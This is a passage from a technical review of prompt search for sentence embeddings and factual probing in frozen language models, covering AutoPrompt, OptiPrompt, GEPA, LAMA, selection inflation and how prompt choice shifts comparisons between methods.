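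This produced 500 templates. The best, *Also called MASK. X*, scored 64.75 on the development set, against 73.44 for the best handwritten one. Jiang and colleagues suspect that defining a word differs too much from representing a sentence. *Also called* does suit the definition of a noun better than a sentence like "A man is playing the guitar," and a large search can't make up for unsuitable candidates.

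### Searching with gradients

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, built templates one token at a time. Their template starts with a few placeholder tokens, all set to the mask symbol, and each step improves one of them:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on a batch of labelled examples. This gives the gradient g of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the placeholder's input vector e.
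2. Score every word w in the vocabulary by e_w · g, where e_w is its input vector. Replacing e with e_w changes the log-probability by roughly (e_w − e) · g, and e · g is the same for every candidate.
3. Run the model on a second batch with each of the k highest-scoring words in turn, and keep the best.
4. Measure the label's likelihood on development data. The search finally returns the template that did best on this measure.

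Each step takes about one forward and one backward pass, plus k more forward passes. Trying every word in BERT's vocabulary would take about 30,000 forward passes. For film reviews, Shin and colleagues tried k = 10 and k = 100 with several template lengths and numbers of label words. This search took two days on eight graphics processors.

The best template for RoBERTa, *X atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally MASK*, classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a template written by hand. For BERT, the search raised accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. These figures are based on the words the models predict at the mask, but the search also works for features if a loss on the vectors replaces the log-probability. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) adapts it this way, changing a randomly chosen placeholder at each step and rejecting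 any replacement that doesn't improve the loss.

AutoPrompt can only use tokens that exist. The network itself receives vectors, though, and nothing requires them to belong to real words. OptiPrompt, which Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced, therefore learns the template's input vectors by gradient descent. All the language model's own weights stay fixed. The original task was recalling facts, such as where a person was born, and the loss was

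L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(MASK = o | t(s))

where the sum runs over the training pairs D of a subject s and a correct answer o, and t(s) is the template with s in the slot. Each type of fact had 800 training pairs and 200 development pairs. The vectors can start at random or from the words of a handwritten template, which worked better.

A sentence has no correct answer o, so Jiang and colleagues used SimCSE's contrastive loss instead. They ran each sentence through BERT twice with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and treated the two slightly different vectors as a matching pair. The loss has the same form as the one Zhang and colleagues used to fine-tune larger models, but without the separate terms for dissimilar sentences. Training started from the handwritten template and ran for five epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 256. They used similarity ratings only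 to check progress on development data.

| Data | Handwritten template | Learned vectors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B development | 73.44 | 80.90 | 7.46 |
| STS-B test | 70.60 | 77.25 | 6.65 |
| Average of seven test sets | 67.85 | 73.59 | 5.74 |

Most of the gain carries over to new data, though SICK-R improves by only 1.4 points. The average is slightly above the 72.74 of ConSERT, a method that fine-tunes BERT itself on unlabelled sentences. The template has seven tokens besides the mask, each with 768 trainable values, for a total of about 5,400, compared with BERT's 110 million.

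### Demonstrations and random strings

A prompt can also include a demonstration, which is a worked example placed before the text. For autoregressive models, Jiang and colleagues put one sentence and a one-word summary of it in front of the PromptEOL template. They built 300 candidate demonstrations. For 100 of them, ChatGPT summarized a sentence from the STS-B training data in one word. The other 200 paired a dictionary definition with the word it defines. For each model, they scored all 300 on the STS-B development set and kept the best.

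Only one of the 300 demonstrations helped the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters), but about 98% helped the 2.7-billion-parameter model. On the seven test sets, the chosen demonstration raised the smaller model's average by 0.46 points and the larger model's by 8.88. The best demonstration for the larger model was "A jockey riding a horse." with the summary *Equestrian*. These demonstrations didn't help with a classifier on top.

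Almost any demonstration would have improved the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score, so a search was hardly necessary. The demonstration selected for the smallest model may have won mostly by luck. It improved the score on the STS-B development set but lowered the STS-B test score from 67.89 to 67.80.

Random strings provide a baseline for all these methods. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, drew 160 strings of random tokens and placed each between a text and the model's answer, where people often write *Answer:*. They scored every string on 64 labelled examples and tested the best one on separate data. They compared this method with OPRO, which shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for better ones. OPRO was also limited to 160 candidates.

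*Answer:* averaged 65.3% accuracy across nine classification tasks and the seven models in the main results, compared with 71.2% for the random strings and 71.4% for OPRO. The searches clearly helped, but OPRO's proposals were barely better than random tokens. These scores are again for the models' answers, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on features.

The searches that score complete prompts compare as follows.

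| Search | Prompts scored | Labelled examples | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, for BERT | at least 8 | 1,500 pairs | at least 24,000 |
| Generated with T5, for BERT | 500 | 1,500 pairs | 1.5 million |
| Demonstrations, per OPT model | 300 | 1,500 pairs | 900,000 |
| Random strings, per model and task | 160 | 64 texts | 10,240 |

### How much of the winner's score is luck

Any score on a limited number of examples depends partly on luck. Luck has probably raised the score of the highest-scoring prompt, so that score tends to overstate how well the prompt will do on new data. This is selection inflation, which statisticians also call the winner's curse.

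Suppose that K prompts are equally good, and that each measured score is off by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. On average, the best measured score then exceeds the true one by c_K s, where

c_K = ∫ x K φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The constant is 1.54 for 10 prompts, 2.16 for 40 and 3.04 for 500, so inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts. It is more sensitive to the number of labelled examples n, because s is proportional to 1/√n.

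For 1,500 pairs near a correlation of 0.7, the standard error s is about 1.3 points on the STS scale. For an accuracy p, s is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 8.1 points for an accuracy of 70% on 32 examples. The expected inflation in points is then:

| Data for choosing | s | 10 prompts | 40 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 pairs, correlation 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 32 pairs, correlation 0.7 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
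| 32 texts, accuracy 70% | 8.1 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 24.6 |

These figures are upper bounds, because all the prompts are scored on the same examples. If the examples happen to be easy, every prompt's score rises, which doesn't give any prompt an advantage over the others. When the errors of any two prompts have correlation r, the inflation in the winner's lead shrinks to c_K s √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve every figure in the table.

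Real differences between the prompts also reduce inflation, since the winner then owes more of its lead to quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for this case. If v is the standard deviation of the prompts' true scores and e is the part of the error that they don't share, the expected inflation is

c_K e² / √(e² + v²)

With 40 prompts and e = 1.3, it is 2.8 points when v = 0 but only 0.7 when v = 5.

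Selection can't explain the 34-point range among the eight handwritten BERT templates. Even if each had the lowest-scoring template's standard error of 2.2 points, eight equally good templates would be expected to span only about 6 points. Selection also can't explain why the best of the 500 generated templates scored 8.7 points below the handwritten one. It can only have raised the score of the best generated template, so the true gap is probably larger.

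With 64 examples, however, inflation can be larger than the real improvement. In Lu and colleagues' search on AG News with Llama 2 7B, the best random string scored 92.2% on the examples used to choose it. On the test set, strings chosen this way averaged 80.7%, barely above the 80.2% for *Answer:*. This 11.5-point drop is within the 13 points of inflation that the formula allows for a true accuracy of 81%, where s is 4.9 points and c_160 is about 2.7.

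Lu and colleagues also tested strings on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and chose and scored them on the same subset of test problems. The best of 160 strings averaged 47.3%, while the average string scored 37.8%. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the subset probably had 64 problems. If so, s is 6.1 points, and luck alone could put the best string up to 16 points ahead of the average. The 9.5-point lead is therefore no evidence that any string was better than the others.

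### Choosing a prompt from a few examples

Prompts seem most useful when there are too few labelled examples to train a classifier, but that is also when choosing a prompt is hardest. Many papers avoided this by giving the model only a few examples while using a large labelled set to choose the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) asked what happens without the larger set.

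They used nine autoregressive models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The task was to complete facts of 41 types, with five examples and an average of 12 candidate prompts for each type. They chose prompts in two ways:

- Cross-validation puts four of the five examples in the prompt, measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this for each example.
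- Minimum description length measures the probability of each example's answer given only the examples before it.

Because the order of the examples also affects the result, they averaged over all 120 possible orders.

The chosen prompts were only slightly better than random ones. They closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and fell 5 to 7 points short of the best. For most of the models, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and about 27% of the time it lowered accuracy by around 13%. It found the best prompt for the largest GPT-3 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to as many as 40 did not consistently improve the results.

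Part of the shortfall of 5 to 7 points may be selection inflation. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its test accuracy, apparently on the same 120 examples they used to score it. At an accuracy of 30%, s is 4.2 points for 120 examples, so the best of 12 equally good prompts could appear up to 6.8 points better than it is. This inflation doesn't affect the comparison with the average prompt, which is the stronger evidence that the selection hardly worked.

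The experiment tested answers rather than frozen features, and scores can vary much more among frozen-feature templates than they did here. Even 32 rated pairs, with a standard error of about 9 points, would usually be enough to reject a BERT template that scores 30 points below another. They would help little in choosing between a full stop and an exclamation mark at the end of a template, where the difference is 4 points.

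### What newer optimizers change

Recent optimizers differ from earlier ones mainly in how they propose candidate prompts. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) keeps a pool of prompts and repeatedly picks one to revise. It favours prompts that do best on at least one validation example, so a prompt that does well on only a few examples can still be chosen despite a mediocre average. GEPA runs the chosen prompt on a few training examples, then has a language model rewrite it based on the results, including the reasoning and any error messages. If the new version does better on those examples, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

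GEPA was 12 percentage points more accurate than MIPROv2, the leading earlier optimizer, on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. It also beat a reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer model runs. None of the six tasks tests sentence features. GEPA's main advantage may not carry over to them, because a feature vector comes with no reasoning for a language model to read.

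Like OptiPrompt, newer methods learn vectors instead of words. *EmbedGrad* (2025) starts from the input vectors of a written prompt and adjusts them on labelled data while the model stays frozen. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) applies learned prompts to text embeddings. It outperformed ordinary prompting and standard prompt tuning on all four frozen models tested.

Selection still inflates scores when the proposals are better, because GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on its validation set. When Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation examples on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions to classify, the validation score rose by 18.8 points, but accuracy on 600 unused examples rose by only 1.2. On TREC, another question-classification task, the validation score rose by 38.8 points and accuracy on unused examples by 19.2. With 256 validation examples, the gains on validation and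 unused examples differed by at most 3 points.

The larger validation set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but didn't produce better prompts. With fewer examples, each candidate takes fewer evaluations to score, so the same budget covers more candidates, which seems to have made up for the noisier choice. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) also suggests that more attempts help. On a logic task, choosing among five new prompts by validation score helped significantly, but checking a single new prompt the same way did not. In that setting, validation seems to help mainly by providing more chances to find a good prompt, and less by rejecting bad ones.

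To check for inflation, one can estimate how far ahead the winner would be by luck alone. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, did this for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On questions that require combining several documents, GEPA's best prompt gained 1.3 points on validation data, less than the 3.8 they expected from luck, and lost 0.8 on test data. On mathematics, it gained 6.0 points on validation data against an expected 3.4, and the improvement carried over to test data. They calculated the expected gain with √(2 ln K) in place of c_K, which is too high for small K (1.48 instead of 0.85 for the three candidates in mathematics), so their test was stricter than necessary.

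A more exact method accounts for all prompts being scored on the same examples. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, resampled the test examples 4,000 times, using the same resample for every prompt. For each resample, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain, leaving only noise, and recorded the largest result among the prompts. The average of these maxima is the lead the best prompt would be expected to have by luck alone.

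They applied this method to toxic comment detection, to improve accuracy for whichever identity group had the lowest. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from luck alone. On a natural language inference dataset, the best gain was larger than luck could explain. For frozen features under direct inference, the method would need almost no extra compute, because once the cosines for each template are stored, resampling the sentence pairs takes no further runs of the model.

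A gain that passes this check may still apply to only one model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group with the lowest initial accuracy. None of the four gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts made accuracy significantly worse on at least one of them. The search had evidently fitted these prompts to Gemma, since luck in the original selection would make gains shrink towards zero on another model but wouldn't turn them into significant losses.

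## Whether an optimised prompt reveals knowledge or adds it

Prompt search can produce gains that carry over to new data, but it's less clear where those gains come from. The new prompt may bring out information that the frozen model already had, or it may carry information from the labelled examples that guided the search. Researchers have examined this most closely with simple facts, such as where a person was born.

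### Facts as fill-in-the-blank sentences

The standard test is LAMA (unrelated to the LLaMA models), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, *born in* and Florence. Each relation has one handwritten template, such as *X was born in MASK.* BERT gets a fact right if the correct object is its most probable word at the mask, out of about 21,000 candidates. Later work mostly uses LAMA's 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database. These facts cover 41 relations, over which BERT-base averaged 31.1%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%.

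The read-out here is the predicted word rather than a feature vector, but BERT computes that word from the hidden state at the mask, the same vector that *PromptBERT* uses as features. A template can affect the prediction only by changing this vector. The vector can also hold information that the top word doesn't show. BERT ranked the correct object among its top ten words for about 60% of the facts, and Petroni and colleagues point out that a model trained on the output could use correct objects ranked just below first.

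### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues found that other templates worked better for some relations, so they described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Let K be the set of facts the model knows and R(t) the set it gets right with template t. If a template can prevent the model from recalling facts it knows but can't add new ones, R(t) is a subset of K for every t. The template with the most correct answers then gives the closest estimate of K's size, so searching for it is a sound way to measure what the model knows.

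In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched for such templates (a different Jiang from the one behind *PromptBERT*). Their method, LPAQA, collects wordings from Wikipedia sentences that contain both subject and object, and paraphrases templates by translating them into German and back. It then keeps the wording that scores best on separate training facts. AutoPrompt, which picks tokens using gradients, and OptiPrompt, which learns input vectors, later raised BERT-base's accuracy further.

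| Template | All facts | One-to-one relations | Without helpful names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (commonest answer) | 22.0 | 1.8 | 23.8 |
| Manual | 31.1 | 68.0 | 21.8 |
| LPAQA, best single prompt | 34.1 | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 59.6 | 38.4 |

The last column leaves out facts that can be guessed from the subject's name. On the remaining facts, the manual templates do worse than always giving the most common answer. The one-to-one relations link countries or regions and their capitals, so guessing a common answer doesn't help, and every search lowered accuracy on these relations. This could mean that the searches gain mostly from guessable answers, or just that the manual templates for capitals were already hard to improve on.

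The argument's weak point is its assumption that R(t) lies inside K. A template that always produces *Paris* gets some birthplaces right without any knowledge of the people. Manual templates can also get answers right this way, so even 31.1% is not a strict lower bound. Searching for the best template makes the problem worse because lucky answers raise a template's score.

LPAQA's gains from prompt search were smaller when common answers carried no extra weight. Jiang, Xu and colleagues also computed an average in which each distinct answer counts equally. On this measure, BERT-base scored 22.8% with the best single-prompt search, the same as with the manual templates. BERT-large gained 2.4 points, compared with 7.1 on the usual measure.

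They also found that BERT-base got 52.6% of facts right with at least one of some forty prompts. The lower-bound argument would make this the best estimate of what the model knows, even though forty prompts that favour different answers give it many guesses at each fact.

### Searching on a network that knows nothing

In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested whether a prompt search can learn from its training facts. Those facts don't overlap with LAMA's, and knowing where Dante was born shouldn't help predict where John Donne was born.

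They first fitted two simple models that don't use BERT. One always gives the relation's most common answer in the training facts and scores 17.3%. (The 22.0% baseline is higher because it takes the most common answer from the test facts.) The other, a naive Bayes classifier, also learns which answers go with which words in the subject's name, and scores 24.6%. It learns, for example, that an organization with *football* in its name probably belongs to FIFA. For the relation *member of*, the first model scores 2.2% and the classifier scores 59.6%.

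They then ran the prompt searches on two altered copies of BERT. One had random input vectors, and the other had random weights throughout, so that it could not know any facts. Averaging their results over the 41 relations gives:

| Search | Pretrained BERT | Random input vectors | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |

When all weights are random, everything OptiPrompt gets right must come from the training facts. With random input vectors, it scores 20.3 points, about 16 of which come from giving a relation's most common answer. Random vectors still differ from word to word, so the learned template can get the rest by linking words in a name to answers, and OptiPrompt reached 45.8% on *member of*.

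AutoPrompt could still learn from the training facts even though it scored zero on a random network, because such a network is hard to steer with a few tokens. On pretrained BERT, its templates for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For the positions people have held, it found *X explorers voting municipal → consecrated MASK*, which made BERT answer *bishop* for every subject. A template of five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can hold at most about 75 bits, which is far too little to store hundreds of facts but plenty to indicate one common answer.

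### Easy facts and hard facts

BERT may also know facts that are easy to guess, so subtracting 16.6 from 48.6 wouldn't measure its knowledge. Zhong and colleagues therefore split LAMA in two. A fact is easy if at least one of three models trained on the training facts gets it right: the naive Bayes classifier or either of the two BERTs fine-tuned from random starting points. This gives 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

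| Template | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Weighted by the number of facts, easy facts account for roughly five sixths of AutoPrompt's gain over the manual templates and a little under two thirds of OptiPrompt's. Search therefore improves results mostly by learning the distribution of answers, but it also elicits more knowledge from BERT. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point gain on hard facts is the best evidence for the second effect. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may be predictable from the training data in ways their three models did not capture, so part of this gain could also be learned from that data.

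The two effects are easier to see in single relations.

| Relation | Template | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Manual | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | LPAQA | 41.5 | 74.7 | 31.9 |
| Position held | Manual | 8.0 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| | LPAQA | 16.1 | 28.5 | 5.1 |
| Musical instrument | Manual | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| | OptiPrompt | 23.6 | 88.1 | 1.4 |
| Religion | LPAQA | 59.8 | 80.7 | 35.6 |
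| | AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 100.0 | 14.6 |

The citizenship relation fits the lower-bound argument. The manual template, *X is MASK citizen*, calls for an adjective such as *Danish*, but the answers in LAMA are country names. With *X is a citizen of MASK*, a country name fits the grammar, and accuracy on hard facts rises from zero to 31.9%.

For the relation "position held", LPAQA changed *X has the position of MASK* to *X has the position of a MASK*. With the added *a*, BERT predicted *bishop* for 50.9% of the subjects instead of 9.5%, though only 27.3% of them were bishops. Overall accuracy doubled, but accuracy on the hard facts did not. For musical instruments, OptiPrompt tripled the overall score but got wrong most of the hard facts that the manual template had got right.

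Facts about religion show why the overall score can't settle whether an optimised prompt reveals knowledge or adds it. AutoPrompt and LPAQA score within a point of each other on these facts, but the easy ones are exactly those with the most common answer. On all the other religions, LPAQA's prompt is more than twice as accurate as AutoPrompt's.

### Is it all guessing?

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) draws the harsher conclusion that better prompts are just the ones that fit the dataset's answers better. The paper tested BERT-large on a new set of facts, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. With the manual templates, the model's precision fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. Its predictions hardly adapted to the new facts. On average, its five most common predictions for a relation covered 52% of the cases, while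 the five most common true answers covered under 8%.

They also masked the subject, as in *MASK was born in MASK*, to see what BERT predicts from the template alone. In more than half of the relations, the resulting answer distribution correlated above 0.6 with BERT's actual predictions on WIKI-UNI. Templates scored higher when this subject-free distribution was closer to the distribution of LAMA's true answers. For people's place of work, *X was born in MASK* scored 40.25%, compared with 11.01% for *X used to work in MASK*, so a search based only on accuracy would choose the template about birthplace over the one about work.

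This is strong evidence that templates bias the answers, but it doesn't rule out that search uncovers some knowledge. The drop on WIKI-UNI could also occur because giving every answer equal weight brings in more rare places and names, which BERT may not have learned. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does better on objects that its training text mentions often. And if better prompts only fitted the answer distribution, the citizenship template shouldn't have helped with so many hard facts.

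### Control tasks for probes

The same doubt arises when researchers train a probe on frozen features, because the probe may learn the task instead of using what the model already knows. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) with features from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

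In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

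The larger probe is 0.1 points better on the real tags, but it learns arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. High accuracy can be misleading even with a linear probe. A linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network placed over ELMo's input vectors, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The difference in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

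A learned template is like a probe at the input end of the network, since both have parameters that labelled examples can shape. Zhong and colleagues modelled their controls on probing work that randomizes the labels, but they randomized the network instead. Random labels would have broken the link between names and answers, one of the patterns they suspected the search was exploiting.

Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real task and on a control task with random tags, doesn't cleanly measure how much the probe has learned by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a prompt reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. The paper questions the assumption that such success comes from the probe alone. Features usually encode which word they came from, and a probe needs only that information to look up a random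 tag.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Because states from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, a probe could score well by recognizing the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

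For similarity features, a template can't earn a good STS score by pushing every text towards one answer, because identical vectors don't rank any pairs. The more likely shortcut is relying on words the texts share. In Stankevičius and Lukoševičius's tests, random token vectors with frequent tokens removed did about as well as BERT's mask vector with the short template. A useful control would be to run the same prompt search on an untrained network, since any gain there can't come from pretraining.

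### What knowledge tests do now

In their survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) discuss whether prompts should be optimised. They find that optimisation improves scores, but that it remains unclear whether the prompts leak new knowledge into the model. Some prompts may work because they resemble the pretraining text, and others because they overfit the distribution of facts. They want evaluations to account for both possibilities, and call for search methods that produce more interpretable prompts. Readable prompts would help people notice when they are asking the model the wrong question, but they aren't a sufficient safeguard, since nobody would suspect the template *X has the position of a MASK*.

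Several studies from 2026 fix a set of questions in advance instead of searching for the best prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *encodes* for the lower-bound idea and *knows* for its opposite. A model *encodes* a fact if it can usually produce the answer in at least one of two tasks that show it the Wikipedia text leading up to that answer. It *knows* the fact only if it usually answers all four test questions about it correctly, two in each direction (for example, which band played its first gig at a particular club, and where that band played its first gig).

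GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% without reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 tests. But those tests compared distributions of scores, so a model could fail on different facts under two phrasings without the tests detecting it. The encoding figure may also include some answers guessed from the surrounding text, though the benchmark filters out answers that are easy to guess.

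Other studies also demand more than one correct answer:

- Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, include a fact only if the model answers both the original question and an independent paraphrase correctly. Among eight small models, between 1.5% and 20.9% of 1,500 questions passed.
- *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) samples ten answers to one question and counts the fact as known if no wrong answer is more frequent than the correct one.

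These rules make lucky answers less likely to count, but they can miss facts that a model would produce under a better prompt. Trained probes can recover some of these facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of three models and found that they ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than the models' own outputs did, by an average relative gap of 40%. Again, it is unclear how much of that gap comes from what the classifiers learned from their labels.

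In multiple-choice tests, the wording of the options also matters. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing only the wrong options on ARC-Easy's science questions lowered accuracy by about 12 to 13%. *PROOF* (2026) treats a result as specific to one prompt and one set of decoding options, records both, and reports a profile of the model's answers instead of a single score. In its tests, the ranking of models was comparatively stable, but individual answers could be much less stable.

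## How prompt choice changes gaps between methods and leaderboard ranks

Papers on text features usually report that a new method scores a few points higher than an old one, or that one model ranks above another on a leaderboard. With other prompts, the gap might have been wider, narrower or reversed. Some researchers have tested this for methods that take features from a frozen model, and others for embedding models, which are trained to turn texts into vectors.

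### Echo embeddings and one-word summaries

Springer and colleagues' echo embeddings let the early tokens of a text use information from later ones, even in an autoregressive model. They put the text into the prompt twice, as in *Rewrite the sentence: X, rewritten sentence: X*, and average the hidden states over the second copy only. Every token in that copy comes after the whole first copy, so it can attend to the complete text. The drawback is that the model has to process the text twice.

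They checked on Mistral 7B that features from the second copy carry information about later words. They took sentences that begin with the same words but end differently, and averaged the features of only the shared words. Without the second copy, this average would be identical for all the sentences. With echo embeddings, a query's average was usually closer to that of its paraphrase than to that of a sentence with a different meaning.

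The main alternative is to ask for a summary in one word and read the last token. To compare the methods fairly, Springer and colleagues drew twelve randomly varied prompts for each. One summary prompt begins *SUMMARIZE THE PARAGRAPH* and ends *IN A WORD*, while another tells the model to *Categorize the query*. For each method they kept the prompt that scored best on FiQA2018, a retrieval dataset of financial questions, and tested it on part of MTEB. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

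| Task type | Plain average | Echo | One-word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 58.21 | 64.06 | 66.01 |
| Pair classification | 73.87 | 75.26 | 81.82 |
| Clustering | 23.85 | 27.02 | 26.48 |
| Retrieval | 20.35 | 23.61 | 19.13 |
| STS | 56.97 | 72.40 | 70.13 |
| Reranking | 54.44 | 60.00 | 66.24 |
| Reported average | 45.88 | 55.07 | 54.96 |

Echo embeddings average 0.11 points higher than the summaries, but that lead depends on how one averages. If each task type counted equally, the summaries would lead by 54.97 to 53.73. The summaries also lead by 73.80 to 72.50 on the seven STS datasets that most papers use, although echo embeddings lead on the table's different set of STS datasets.

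The order also depends on which dataset is used to choose the prompts. Springer and colleagues repeated the choice with one dataset from each task type, and got these averages:

| Prompt chosen on | Mistral 7B: echo | Mistral 7B: summary | LLaMA 2 7B: echo | LLaMA 2 7B: summary | LLaMA 2 13B: echo | LLaMA 2 13B: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 55.57 | 55.22 | 49.85 | 52.34 | 55.02 | 54.52 |
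| Pair classification | 54.15 | 55.22 | 51.47 | 52.34 | 53.55 | 54.52 |
| Clustering | 51.81 | 53.43 | 48.75 | 45.85 | 54.32 | 46.50 |
| Retrieval | 55.07 | 54.96 | 50.26 | 54.02 | 55.60 | 54.52 |
| STS | 55.57 | 54.96 | 51.96 | 54.02 | 54.85 | 54.52 |
| Reranking | 54.15 | 51.55 | 50.51 | 47.83 | 53.02 | 48.36 |

The summaries score higher in 7 of the 18 comparisons: two on Mistral, four on LLaMA 2 7B and one on the larger LLaMA 2. Someone who tested only LLaMA 2 7B and chose prompts on the retrieval dataset would have reported that summaries win by almost 4 points. Had they chosen prompts on the clustering dataset, they would have reported that echo embeddings win by about 3.

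Springer and colleagues found summaries much more sensitive to wording than echo embeddings. The table shows this for the two LLaMA 2 models, where the summary averages range over about 8 points and the echo averages over about 3. On Mistral, both range over a little less than 4. These ranges include only prompts that ranked first on at least one dataset, so they understate the spread over all twelve prompts.

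They suspect that echo embeddings are less sensitive to wording because the method encodes the whole text more directly. But plain averages were also fairly insensitive to wording, even though their early tokens don't encode the whole text. The read-out seems a better explanation, because both methods average over the text's own tokens, while the summary method depends on a single token at the end of the prompt.

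The gap between echo embeddings and plain averaging is much more robust to prompt choice. On each of the three models, the lowest average score for echo embeddings in the table is about 3 to 6 points above the highest for plain averaging with any prompt. Fine-tuning shrinks this gap too. After Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral with each method, echo embeddings scored 64.68 on the whole English MTEB and the ordinary method scored 63.98, with both reading the last token.

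### Gains over the standard one-word template

Four later methods build on PromptEOL, the standard one-word template, and report their gains over it. Two of them, Pretended CoT and Knowledge Enhancement, only put a fixed sentence in front of the template, while the other two do more than that.

*Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MetaEOL, which averages the features from eight prompts. GPT-4 wrote two prompts for each of four tasks, which were classifying a text, judging its sentiment, identifying paraphrases and extracting information. Each prompt asks for a one-word answer, and using several is meant to capture more of a text than one word can. For a favourable film review, for example, Mistral's most likely next words were mostly *a*, *the*, *this* and similar words with PromptEOL's prompt, but included *positive*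 and *good* with the sentiment prompts.

*Token Prepending* changes the computation inside the model. It inserts a placeholder token before the text, and after each of the early layers it overwrites the placeholder's hidden state with that of the prompt's last token. In the next layer, every word of the text can draw on the placeholder, which now holds a rough summary of the whole text. The overwriting stops after about the eighth layer. The features come from the last token's hidden state in a later layer, usually not the final one.

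The table gives results on LLaMA 2 7B. The STS column is the average over the seven datasets under direct inference. The other column is the average accuracy of logistic-regression probes on seven classification tasks.

| Method | STS average | Gain | Probe accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEOL | 70.03 | – | 90.94 | – |
| Pretended CoT | 76.86 | +6.83 | 90.75 | −0.19 |
| Knowledge Enhancement | 77.14 | +7.11 | 90.93 | −0.01 |
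| MetaEOL | 75.96 | +5.93 | 91.81 | +0.87 |
| PromptEOL with Token Prepending | 77.19 | +7.16 | 91.42 | +0.48 |

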